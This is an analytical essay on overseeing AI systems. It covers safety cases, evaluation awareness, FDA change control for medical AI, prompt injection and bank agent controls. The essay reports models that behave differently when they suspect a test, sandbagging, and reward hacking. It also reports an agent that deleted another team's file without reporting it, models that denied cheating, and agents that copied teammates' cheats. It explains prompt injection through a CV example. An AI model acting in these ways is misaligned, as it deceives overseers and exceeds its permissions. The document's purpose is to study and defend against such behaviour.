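A tumour detector treats a test scan like any other, but a language model may notice that a scenario looks artificial, and recent models often do. Alignment evaluations check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, for example by giving it a chance to break a rule unobserved. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in such an evaluation in 96% of cases. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in the accompanying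 paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than they expected.

The 96% figure doesn't by itself show that the model behaved better because it suspected a test. If it also suspected a test in 96% of its ordinary work, the results might carry over quite well. The evidence would be invalid if the model could tell tests from ordinary work and behaved differently in each.

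There are early signs of this. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during its behavioural audits and linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company published little or nothing about how those choices changed. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured such a change in one scenario designed to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

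This was a couple of days' work on a single scenario, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, a developer who had run only the labelled version would have underestimated the cheating in the unlabelled one by a factor of nearly five. Running more tests of the same kind wouldn't help, because the zero-failure bound for the bank's complaints assistant depends on tests that resemble real use. If the model can recognise the tests, 300,000 of them without a failure only bound its failure rate in situations it classifies as tests.

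Inability arguments have a related weakness, because a model could do badly on tests on purpose. In late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute found that models could sometimes do this when told to, but it had no evidence of them doing it spontaneously, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). Those models are now a year old, so the finding is only weak reassurance about current ones. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that awareness of evaluations "may be more prevalent than we believe".

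### Doubt, outside review and narrower claims

Defenders of safety cases respond to confirmation bias by making doubt part of the procedure. Hawkins proposes that engineers stop after each layer of the argument, list the ways it could be wrong, and deal with them before continuing. At the clinic, someone might object to claim 3 on the grounds that the doctors read more carefully than usual because they knew they were in an experiment. The company could then plant errors during normal work, with the clinic's agreement and a second person checking every note before it's filed. If the doctors now catch 90 of 200 errors instead of 150, the company has found a serious problem before it affects a patient.

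The RobotCorp table is a good example of stating doubts openly. But a developer could list twenty defeaters, leave half unresolved and release the model anyway, so somebody needs the authority to decide which defeaters block a release.

Independent reviewers are well placed to raise doubts if they have enough access and can publish what they find. Access to Anthropic's internal documents let METR discover how the survey worked. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review, although it didn't remove anything, and METR wants to limit such vetoes to redacting sensitive information. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. It points out that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.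 Evaluators who work inside a company for months may come to share its assumptions, so they would still need to report to someone other than the company.

Feakins and colleagues make this criticism more broadly, arguing that most frontier safety cases amount to the claim that the developer tested a finished model and found nothing wrong. Engineers trust an aircraft engine mainly because of decisions made throughout its design, and a test such as firing birds into it is one check among many. For a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, Feakins and colleagues would want evidence about what the developer removed from the training data, how it trained the model to refuse, what filters it added, and who accepted the remaining risk.

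This is the best of the recent critiques, and developers have started to respond. Anthropic's August report includes claims about its training processes and how its staff use the models. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) likewise says a developer should be able to show that training never rewarded a model for subverting its developer. Evidence about development will probably be weaker for AI than for engines, though. An engineer who thickens a turbine blade can calculate the effect, while a developer who changes the training data usually has to train the model and test it to find out.

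The remaining reply is to make a narrower claim, as the clinic's safety case does by covering one product and one task instead of a whole model.

### What a convincing case would need

Most of the method carries over to products like the note-taking tool. The company can define the setting, argue hazard by hazard, record its doubts and name the person who accepts the remaining risk. For a general-purpose model as a whole, the structure still helps reviewers find the weakest claim, but it can't supply a complete list of hazards or make the tests representative. A convincing case for such a model would need at least the following:

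- A claim with an end date. The developer would state which version and uses it covers, and which test result or change to the model would cancel it.
- A threshold that somebody other than the developer chose before seeing the results.
- Evidence from training and internal use as well as from the finished model.
- A measurement of how much the model's behaviour depends on whether it suspects a test.
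- Reviewers who can see the underlying evidence and publish their conclusions without the developer's permission.

Measuring test recognition is the hardest of these. Volkswagen once programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests, and European regulators later added tests on ordinary roads. A developer could do something similar by giving a model the same 1,000 tasks with and without signs of a test, then comparing both sets of results with a sample of its real work. If the model broke the rules in about 2% of each, the tests would be credible evidence. If it broke them in 1% of the obvious tests and 5% of the real work, the developer would have to base its argument on the real work. That is possible for common, minor failures, but learning about catastrophic failures this way would be dangerous.

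## Approvals after model updates and new capabilities

A good safety case lists the conditions that would invalidate it, but most approvals don't. A US medical device clearance, for example, has no expiry date. It covers the device the FDA reviewed, and change-control rules determine which later versions it also covers. These rules work well when the manufacturer decides what changes, but much less well when a supplier replaces the general-purpose model inside the device, or when a new version can do things that nobody tested.

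### Ordinary change control

The manufacturer of a moderate-risk device has to file a new 510(k) if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or substantially alters the intended use. For high-risk devices, most changes that affect safety or effectiveness at all need a supplement to the original approval. Manufacturers can make smaller changes without asking for permission, as long as they document them.

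If the company that makes the software for flagging possible brain bleeds moves a button, it only has to record the change in its files. Retraining the network on 20,000 new scans probably requires a new submission, because it might change which bleeds the software finds. A company that retrained every quarter would have to file four times a year, and hospitals would keep using the version that misses more bleeds while the company waited for each decision.

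The FDA proposed a way around this problem in 2019. Covington notes that the first predetermined change control plans appeared in 2020, before Congress wrote them into law in December 2022. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), reissued in August 2025, gives the details.

### Approving a change in advance

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets a manufacturer get permission for a change before making it. Yujan Shrestha of Innolitics compares it to a way of writing software in which the tests come first, except that "you're getting your tests pre-approved". A plan has three parts:

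1. A description of the changes. The manufacturer lists a limited number of specific changes, how often it expects to make them, whether people or software will carry them out, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
2. A test protocol. For each change, the manufacturer explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It sets the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data separate from the training data.
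3. An impact assessment. The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone, then considers how the changes affect one another and what they add up to.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it authorises both, the manufacturer can later make any listed change without a new submission, provided it follows the protocol. The manufacturer retrains the model, runs the agreed tests, updates the labelling and records what it did. If the new version fails a test and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it can't release that version.

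The permission is narrow, because every change must keep the device within its intended use. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a tool helps doctors assess skin lesions. Its plan covers new smartphones whose cameras meet a stated specification, but not a thermal camera or a version for patients. A company that makes a planned change but departs from the agreed test method will usually need a new submission too. If it releases the change without one, the FDA can seek to seize the product.

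The agency also wants manufacturers to compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. Suppose an update to the brain-bleed software passes if its detection rate is no more than 2 percentage points below the previous version's. Ten updates could each lower the rate by 2 points and pass, leaving it 20 points below the original's. Comparing each version with the original would reveal the decline.

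### An update to a narrow model

Fibresolve, made by Imvaria, analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024, along with a plan for future changes. The second version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and reverts to the first version when those data are missing.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the old and new versions of the system on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Under the plan, the new version could not be more than 10 percentage points worse than the old one. The new version found 37 of the 83 cases, compared with 34 for the old version, and wrongly flagged 26 of the 217 patients without the disease, compared with 29.

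The 95% confidence interval for the change in the share of cases found runs from a loss of 1.2 percentage points to a gain of 9.1. The test therefore doesn't show that the update helped, but it rules out a loss of 10 points, as the plan required. The manufacturer is among the authors' affiliations, so this isn't an independent check. Reusing the same patients makes the comparison precise, but the comparison will become less informative if Imvaria reuses them for many updates and keeps only the versions that happen to do well on those 300 people.

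The plan suits this kind of update because Imvaria chose the change, trained the new model and could compare its output with diagnoses mostly supported by surgical tissue.

Few AI devices have a predetermined change control plan, however. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one, or 5.4%. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), whose *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* is the source of these figures, call the low use a possible missed opportunity and say that the barriers remain unidentified. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices, or 16.7%. The two counts seem to use different sets of devices, but in both, most devices still rely on ordinary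 change control.

The EU's AI Act similarly requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, unless the provider defined the change in advance. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the law doesn't specify how detailed that definition has to be.

### When the supplier changes the model

Suppose a company sells a device that answers patients' questions after a hip replacement, using a language model rented from a supplier. The supplier announces that it will retire the model in three months and offers a newer one.

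The company would struggle to write a change plan for this. It would have to describe the new model before the supplier built it, and saying that it will move to the supplier's next model isn't specific enough. The protocol is also supposed to cover how the data was collected and the model trained, which the company can't explain because the supplier did both. The company can test the finished device, but it can't say much about the impact of a change without knowing what changed.

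One possible answer is a plan that permits any replacement model that passes a demanding set of tests. The FDA acknowledges that more comprehensive testing could support a broader set of changes. But the plan would then rely almost entirely on the tests to catch unsafe replacements, and tests of an open-ended device can cover only a sample of what patients might ask. The problem is easier for UpDoc, the insulin app, because its conversational model doesn't set the dose.

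The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper leaves open how changes to the generative AI models in medical devices should be handled. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists three sources of change the agency is considering: modifications the manufacturer intends, passive evolution of the model, and updates by the company that supplies it. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes possible responses ranging from a note in the manufacturer's own records to FDA authorisation before the change. The agency also asks how manufacturers should detect a supplier's update.

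Only noting the change in the records would be too little if the new model gives different advice about blood clots. Requiring authorisation every time could leave the hip device without a legal version, because the FDA's review might easily take longer than the supplier's three months' notice. A middle course would be to require authorisation only when the device fails certain tests or gains a new function, but somebody would have to recognise the new function.

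At the FDA's advisory meeting in November 2024, Keith Dreyer of Mass General Brigham, a hospital group, suggested that manufacturers continuously track a device's outputs and separately validate any change in the foundation model. This is sensible, although manufacturers can only validate changes they know about.

### Abilities that the approval tests missed

Even narrow models can gain abilities their makers didn't plan for. The FDA gives the hypothetical example of intensive-care software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer retrains it under a plan to improve its performance. The retrained model is no better at the original task, but it can now predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new submission to advertise this ability, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

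That control works because the manufacturer noticed the ability and wanted to claim it. Suppose the new model behind the hip device can interpret photographs, which the old one couldn't. If the manufacturer has left the upload button on, patients can send pictures of their wounds and ask whether the wounds are infected. The device would then be assessing infections, although the manufacturer has neither claimed nor tested that ability.

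Whether such gains arrive suddenly is disputed. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and nobody could predict it by extrapolating from them.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and only a perfect answer counts. If a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁵. As *p* rises from 60% to 80% to 95%, the score goes from 8% to 33% to 77%, so steady improvement on single digits looks like a jump.

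Later work supports parts of both positions. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that performance on some tasks stayed near chance until a model's error in predicting text fell below a threshold, even with finer scoring. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found that training smaller models on a task could help forecast when larger ones would become able to do it. Only some jumps are therefore products of the scoring, and developers can anticipate some of them.

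A regulator doesn't need to settle this dispute, because any ability that the approval tests didn't reveal weakens the approval, however the ability arose.

An AI model's cybersecurity capabilities can change a lot between versions. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that these two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never compromised it. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so the result doesn't show that they could compromise a well-defended company.

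It also doesn't show that the underlying skills arrived suddenly, because compromising a whole network is scored as all or nothing, like getting all five digits right. But a buyer who judged the later models by the earlier model's failures would have been badly wrong.

### How fast models and rules change

METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them. At that pace, time horizons grow by a factor of 2^(*m*/3.6) in *m* months. The table applies this formula to some regulatory processes.

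| Process | Duration | Growth in time horizon at METR's current pace |
|---|---|---|
| FDA's comment period on generative devices | 2 months | 1.5 times |
| Latest delay to the aviation standard for machine learning | 6 months | 3 times |
| One yearly review of a model | 12 months | 10 times |
| FDA's guidance on change plans, from draft to final version | 20 months | 47 times |

The aviation standards group has been working since 2019. The FDA took more than five and a half years to go from its first discussion paper on change plans to final guidance. Applying METR's current pace to periods that long would be misleading.

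The comparison shows that a yearly review is too slow for a product that automatically switches to its supplier's newest model. Tests that challenged last December's model may be trivial for this December's, and they won't cover the longer tasks the new model can do. A rule that names a particular test, or assumes that models lack some ability, will also go out of date quickly.

METR's tasks are mostly about software, so its results don't show that a product becomes ten times more dangerous in a year. A model that can work on a program for 20 hours isn't necessarily better or worse at advising a patient about a swollen leg. A frozen model in an aircraft doesn't become more capable when a laboratory releases a new one. Not all rules need to change as fast as the models do. A duty to show that a device is safe and effective can last for decades, even if the tests used to meet it have to change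 every few months.

### Pinned versions and repeated tests

The simplest remedy is to stop the model from changing. A company can "pin" a version, so that its product keeps using that exact model until the company switches. This gives the company time to test a replacement properly. But the supplier may retire the old version, and whether it has to give notice depends on the contract. Companies that download a model and run it themselves can keep it for as long as they like.

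A model can become unsafe even if it is pinned to the version the regulator approved, because the conditions in which it was safe can change. If doctors' advice on blood thinners changes in March, a version from January may keep giving the old advice. Patients may also start using the model in new ways, and attackers may find new ways to trick it.

When the company does switch, it needs regression tests, which check whether the new version still does what the old one did. Suppose the old model answers 1,940 of 2,000 test questions about hip replacements correctly and the new one answers 1,960, correcting 50 old mistakes but making 30 new ones. If many of the new mistakes concern signs of a blood clot, the company shouldn't release the new model, even though its total score is higher. The tests should therefore have a pass mark for each type of serious error as well as for the total score.

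Regression tests check for lost abilities and can't detect new ones. For example, a set of written questions wouldn't reveal that the hip device can now interpret photographs. The company also has to compare the inputs and abilities of the old and new models, then either test the additions or block them with ordinary software.

Re-benchmarking means repeating the pre-approval tests on a schedule, with the same pass marks. It can detect unannounced changes. In 2024, Innolitics asked the FDA whether a nightly performance test would be enough to catch a supplier that changed its model without warning.

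The main advantage of retesting is speed. Suppose an unannounced update raises the hip device's rate of serious errors from 1 in 1,000 conversations to 3 in 1,000, and clinicians review a random 200 of its 20,000 conversations each week. Over ten weeks, they would expect to find about six serious errors instead of two. By then, patients would have received about 400 more bad answers than they would have without the update. If the company repeats 5,000 test questions overnight, it should see about 15 failures instead of 5 the next morning.

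This works only if the test questions resemble what patients ask and somebody can mark 5,000 answers quickly. Another language model would probably do the marking. According to Innolitics, the FDA would expect a model used in this way to be as independent as a human expert. The company should also use a fixed version of the marking model, since otherwise a change in the scores might come from the marker rather than the device. Public tests are also weaker evidence because a supplier's next model may have been trained on the questions.

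### Less evidence before approval, more monitoring after it

The FDA's idea of accepting less evidence before approval in exchange for more monitoring afterwards matters most for devices that keep changing. Crowell & Moring list three forms this monitoring could take: re-benchmarking, regular clinician review of real conversations, and checks for gradual decline.

Innolitics makes the strongest case for the trade. A study before approval tests one version on one group of patients months before launch, while monitoring measures the version patients are using and can find failures nobody predicted. The trade also lets a small company earn money before it has paid for all its evidence. Innolitics has a commercial interest in cheaper approvals, but it is right that studies go out of date. If the hip device changes models twice a year, a two-year trial would mostly describe versions patients no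 longer use.

The most serious objection is that monitoring often doesn't happen. Dreyer told the FDA's committee that many cleared AI devices still lacked enough oversight in real use, after a decade of AI in radiology. Dale Webster of Google explained that generative devices would be even harder to monitor because people have to judge their answers, whereas software can automatically check whether an image classifier was right. This makes large-scale monitoring of generative devices slow and costly. Thomas Maddox, who had opposed dictating how clinicians use AI, warned that heavy monitoring duties could also prevent small and rural hospitals from using these tools.

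The FDA's existing systems don't fill this gap. According to *AEGIS*, the agency's adverse event database can't capture a gradual decline because it isn't a reportable event. Lenz points out that design changes trigger new checks after release under current quality rules, but a generative device's performance may drift without any distinct change. She thinks the FDA's ideas for monitoring may require new legal powers. Without them, the agency could give up pre-approval evidence and then be unable to demand the monitoring meant to replace it.

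Monitoring is also much easier when an expert already checks every output. Nina Kottler of Radiology Partners told the committee about a study of 3,000 radiology reports drafted by a generative system. Experts found clinically significant errors in 4.8% of the drafts, but in only 1% after radiologists had edited them. The manufacturer can use each edit to see where the draft might have been wrong, though Peter Elkin cautioned that one doctor's correction isn't always right. The hip device's manufacturer gets no such edits from a patient who asks about a swollen leg, and the patient may act on the reply.

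The trade is therefore reasonable for tools whose mistakes are mild, visible and easy to reverse, such as a drafting aid for radiologists. It's a bad one for a device that could occasionally tell a patient with a blood clot to rest at home, because monitoring would detect that failure only after some patients had followed the advice. Robert Steinbrook of the consumer group Public Citizen instead wanted the FDA to presume that some generative devices belong in the highest risk class, or to create stricter routes to approval.

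Steven Posnack, another participant, suggested a "prescale" phase of limited, controlled use before a device's national launch. The same approach could work for a change of model. The hip device's manufacturer could give the new version to 500 patients in hospitals where a nurse reads every reply before it goes out, and keep everyone else on the pinned version. If the nurses stopped 12 dangerous replies in the first month, the manufacturer would have found the problem before any patient saw one. This would cost more than an overnight test and still wouldn't catch a failure that happens once in 100,000 conversations. The supplier would also have to keep both versions running for a few months.

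## Cybersecurity frameworks and AI agents

Cybersecurity frameworks seem better suited to AI agents than rules on validation or approval, because cybersecurity frameworks limit what a person or program can do in a computer system, whether or not anyone has shown that it will behave well. These limits matter because agents are harder to supervise through human review. A nurse who reads every AI-drafted reply can stop a dangerous one before a patient sees it, but an agent may have paid an invoice or deleted a file before anyone looks at its work.

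Security teams make four assumptions: they know which machines, software and data the firm has; every person and program has an identity with set permissions; suppliers can patch flaws once they're found; and outsiders are kept out of the firm's systems. A bank's payments server fits all four, because it's in the bank's inventory, twelve employees can log in, the supplier sends patches, and a firewall blocks connections from the internet.

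A bank can also add an AI assistant to its asset inventory and give it an identity. But nobody can patch a language model the way they patch a server, and an assistant that reads customers' emails brings text written by outsiders inside the firewall.

### NIST's profile and overlays

Many American firms organise their security around the Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft, goes through the framework's 106 desired outcomes, such as keeping an inventory of software, and notes what AI changes about each. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Such attackers are a growing concern now that models can compromise an entire simulated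 company network.

For many outcomes, the draft's only comment is that "standard cybersecurity practices apply", and this is often right. A model's weights are a large file, so a bank that runs its own model can encrypt the file, restrict who can copy it and log every access. If an attacker slips false records into the training data, the bank can look up where each record came from and restore a clean copy of the data and the model. If an interface lets strangers query a model without logging in, the bank can require a login, as it would for any other system.

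These measures probably cover most of the security risk from a narrow model. An attacker may still craft a transaction that a fraud detector misclassifies, and the draft treats such inputs as a new class of vulnerability. But the attack only produces a wrong score, because the detector can't take actions such as sending email.

General-purpose models fit these frameworks less well. Suppliers increasingly build AI into existing software, so a firm may not know how many models it uses. The firm also has less control over what an AI search shares, because the search retrieves records by meaning, whereas a conventional database returns exactly the records that a query specifies. And if researchers find a weakness that earlier versions of a model share, restoring a backup won't remove it. Megas and colleagues concede that building a model without the weakness may be difficult.

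The draft recommends giving each agent its own traceable identity and only the permissions its role requires. It also recommends restricting agents' ability to run code, and applying the same precautions to agents used for defence as to privileged users (people with unusually broad access, such as system administrators). These recommendations extend existing practice. The draft also says that AI systems may need new policies on permissions because they can interact in complex and unpredictable ways, but it doesn't supply those policies.

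More detailed guidance is supposed to come from "overlays", each of which selects and adapts controls for a particular use from SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security controls. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, which took its current name in October 2026, lists planned overlays for generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. So far NIST has published only an annotated outline for predictive AI, in January 2026. The profile also has a new name, and its project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, gives its status as "Reviewing Comments".

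NIST has therefore made the most progress on the narrow models its framework already suited. A firm that deploys agents today can use the draft profile as a checklist, but NIST has not finished an overlay that specifies which controls an agent needs.

### Why a language model can't separate instructions from data

Prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that a model reads, resembles an old attack on databases called SQL injection. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against relying on this comparison. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argues that the two attacks need different defences.

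SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A badly written web application pastes whatever a visitor types into a form into an SQL command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can change the command, and the database may then reveal or delete its records.

The fix is to send the command and the visitor's text separately. The program first sends the database a command with a blank in it, such as "find the customer whose name is ___". The database determines what the command does before it receives the text for the blank. Even if the visitor types valid SQL, the database only searches for a customer with that text as their name.

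A language model has no such blank. It receives the bank's instructions and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts what should come next. The bank can put a label before the email to mark it as untrusted, but the label is just more tokens. Developers can also train the model to give priority to the bank's instructions. This makes the model more likely to ignore planted text, but it can still act on it.

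David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in their CV that tells the model to approve it for interview. This lets the candidate use authority that the model has and they lack. Security specialists use the term "confused deputy" for a program that outsiders can trick in this way. They can usually repair such a program, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable" and thinks this kind of attack, called prompt injection, may never have a complete fix. A language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

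Filters that block suspicious phrases don't solve prompt injection, because an attacker can always reword an instruction. David C warns buyers about any product whose seller claims it can "stop" these attacks.

Test results are consistent with this view. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety and security, ran a contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to get 13 leading models to follow planted instructions. Gray Swan's *Latest News* reported in March 2026 that "no model came out clean". In Gray Swan's November contest, people tried to make models break their rules. They succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against the most resistant of 24 models and 11.4% against the least resistant, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

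Emails cost almost nothing to send, so an attacker can make up for a 0.3% success rate by sending many. If the attempts are independent, sending 1,000 emails gives a 95% chance of getting through at least once. But the bank also gets 1,000 chances to notice the attack, and David C recommends logging enough of a system's activity to catch attackers while they are still refining their method.

### An assistant that pays invoices

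A bank might use an assistant to pay its suppliers. The assistant would read the invoices inbox, compare each invoice with the bank's orders and send the money, making about 400 payments a day. Anyone who knows the inbox's address can email it, so an attacker could send an invoice with a hidden instruction to pay a different account.

The bank's first defence is least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the permissions its job requires. The assistant can read only this inbox and pay only the accounts of suppliers that staff have already approved. (Examiners may ask about such permissions under the OCC's November framework.) Ordinary software now blocks the payment requested in the hidden sentence, however persuasive the sentence is. But the assistant can still misuse the permissions it has. It might pay a real supplier twice, or pay a dishonest supplier's inflated invoice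 because the supplier wrote on it that a manager had agreed to the higher price.

David C recommends a stricter rule, which came out of an online discussion between two developers. When a model processes text from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's. A stranger can't order payments from the bank, so an assistant that reads a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either.

Taken literally, this rule would prevent the bank from using the assistant for this work. The bank can get round that by splitting the work. A model with no access to payments reads each email and fills in a form with a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount. Ordinary software then compares the form with the bank's order, pays if everything matches, and otherwise sends the invoice to a clerk. A hidden instruction could still change a number on the form, but it couldn't change how the software processes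 the form.

Human approval can stop some of the remaining errors. A clerk may know that the bank has already paid an invoice, or that the manager named in the note left last year. She can catch such errors only if she sees the original invoice and order, because the planted text may have distorted the assistant's summary as well as the payment. NIST's draft suggests human approval or an automated policy check before an agent changes a network. The FDA's discussion paper proposes testing whether medical agents ask a human before taking irreversible steps.

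Transaction limits help when every other control has failed. If the bank caps the assistant at $5,000 a payment and $50,000 a day, the most the bank can lose is the daily cap multiplied by the number of days before someone notices. An attacker who stays under the caps could take up to $1 million if staff check the accounts monthly (about every 20 working days), or $250,000 if they check weekly. Payment limits don't stop the assistant from emailing a supplier's bank details to a stranger, so the bank also has to restrict where it can send messages.

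Together, these controls should make the bank fairly safe, but they also remove most of the system's agency. The result is payment software with a language model that reads invoices, much as UpDoc's conversational model collects readings while a fixed rule sets the insulin dose. This design suits paying invoices because the steps hardly vary. It would be much less useful for an assistant that has to work out what to do, such as one that investigates why a payment went missing.

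### How often reviewers catch mistakes

The effectiveness of human approval depends on the reviewer and varies widely. In the radiology study that Nina Kottler described to the FDA's committee, radiologists' edits cut the share of AI-drafted reports with significant errors by about four-fifths.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that radiologists classified mammograms much less accurately when they were shown a wrong suggestion. The study gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

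The two studies measured different tasks, so neither gives a figure that a bank could apply to invoices. But the mammography result is a warning about approval screens, which usually show the reviewer a recommendation and a button to accept it. If 398 of the assistant's 400 daily payments are correct, the clerk will also get used to pressing the button. She could therefore become less likely to catch an error as the assistant becomes more accurate.

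To address this, the bank could have ordinary software clear the 380 invoices that exactly match an order, leaving the clerk with 20. She could then spend 20 minutes on each in the nearly seven hours it would take to review all 400 at a minute each. She could also decide what to do about an invoice before she sees the assistant's recommendation. The bank could plant a few false invoices each week and count how many she catches.

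### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea (The Record, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). According to a Futurism report on Binance's own investigation, the attackers prepared for months, used sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool.

The security executive Ori Segal argues that the only new element was this AI tool, which belonged to Binance rather than the attacker, and that the other steps needed no AI. The Jerusalem Post reported his view in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools* (2026).

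If Segal is right, the theft supports parts of both positions on existing frameworks. Fake recruiters have deceived employees for years, and security teams already have training and access controls against them. But those controls have to cover the firm's AI tools as well as its people. The case is weaker evidence about prompt injection, because an attacker can also hijack a tool by stealing the password or key that controls it.

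### Agents that misbehave without an attacker

Agents also break rules when nobody has attacked them. One of Gray Swan's tests asks an agent to free up space in storage that several software teams share. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a run in which the agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. Nobody had planted an instruction to delete it, and the agent evidently had permission to delete files. Least privilege can prevent this kind of harm only if the firm can define in advance which files the agent should leave alone.

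The test measures "reward hacking", in which an agent gets credit for a task by cheating. Gray Swan runs each model through 25 scenarios and averages the share of runs in which it cheats. In the December 2026 results, rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0% of runs.

A firm can therefore reduce this risk a great deal by choosing its model carefully. But Astra's cheating rate on the firm's own tasks may differ from 0.8%, because the rate depends on the scenario and perhaps on whether the model suspects it is being tested, as Claude Fable 5.2's rate seemed to in peralice's experiment.

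The UK AI Security Institute found cheating in all five frontier models it examined on cybersecurity tasks in July. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of them didn't admit it when asked. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The models searched the internet for answers or attacked systems outside the task. Reading their written reasoning didn't reveal every case.

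In one run, a configuration error made the task impossible. The model kept trying to solve it and eventually ran code that reached an internet service outside the institute's systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage. The incident is good evidence that ordinary security controls are still worth having, because one of them detected behaviour that nobody had predicted.

CAISI, NIST's centre for AI standards, has also found that agents can use their tools to cheat on its evaluations, and it has built software to search old transcripts for examples. Outside the laboratory, *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond its task and engaged in some form of deception. The list can't be used to estimate how often such incidents happen, because nobody knows how many tasks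 agents completed without incident.

### When agents check one another

Banks have long had one employee enter a payment and another check and approve it. If each misses 1 error in 10, and their mistakes are independent, only 1 error in 100 gets past both. A bank might hope to get the same protection by having a second AI agent check the first.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. Its 17 experiments gave about 20,000 agents coding problems with one faulty test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. An agent cheated if it wrote code specifically to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

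When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then placed agents in teams with a shared record of each member's work, in which the system labelled each piece of code accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where the record had no labels, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

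An AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. This kept bad code out of the finished product but did not stop other agents from trying the same thing. Of the 172 agents that saw a cheat, 59 still cheated, although the record showed the cheat as rejected in nearly every case. Removing rejected work from the record would be better than leaving it there with a label.

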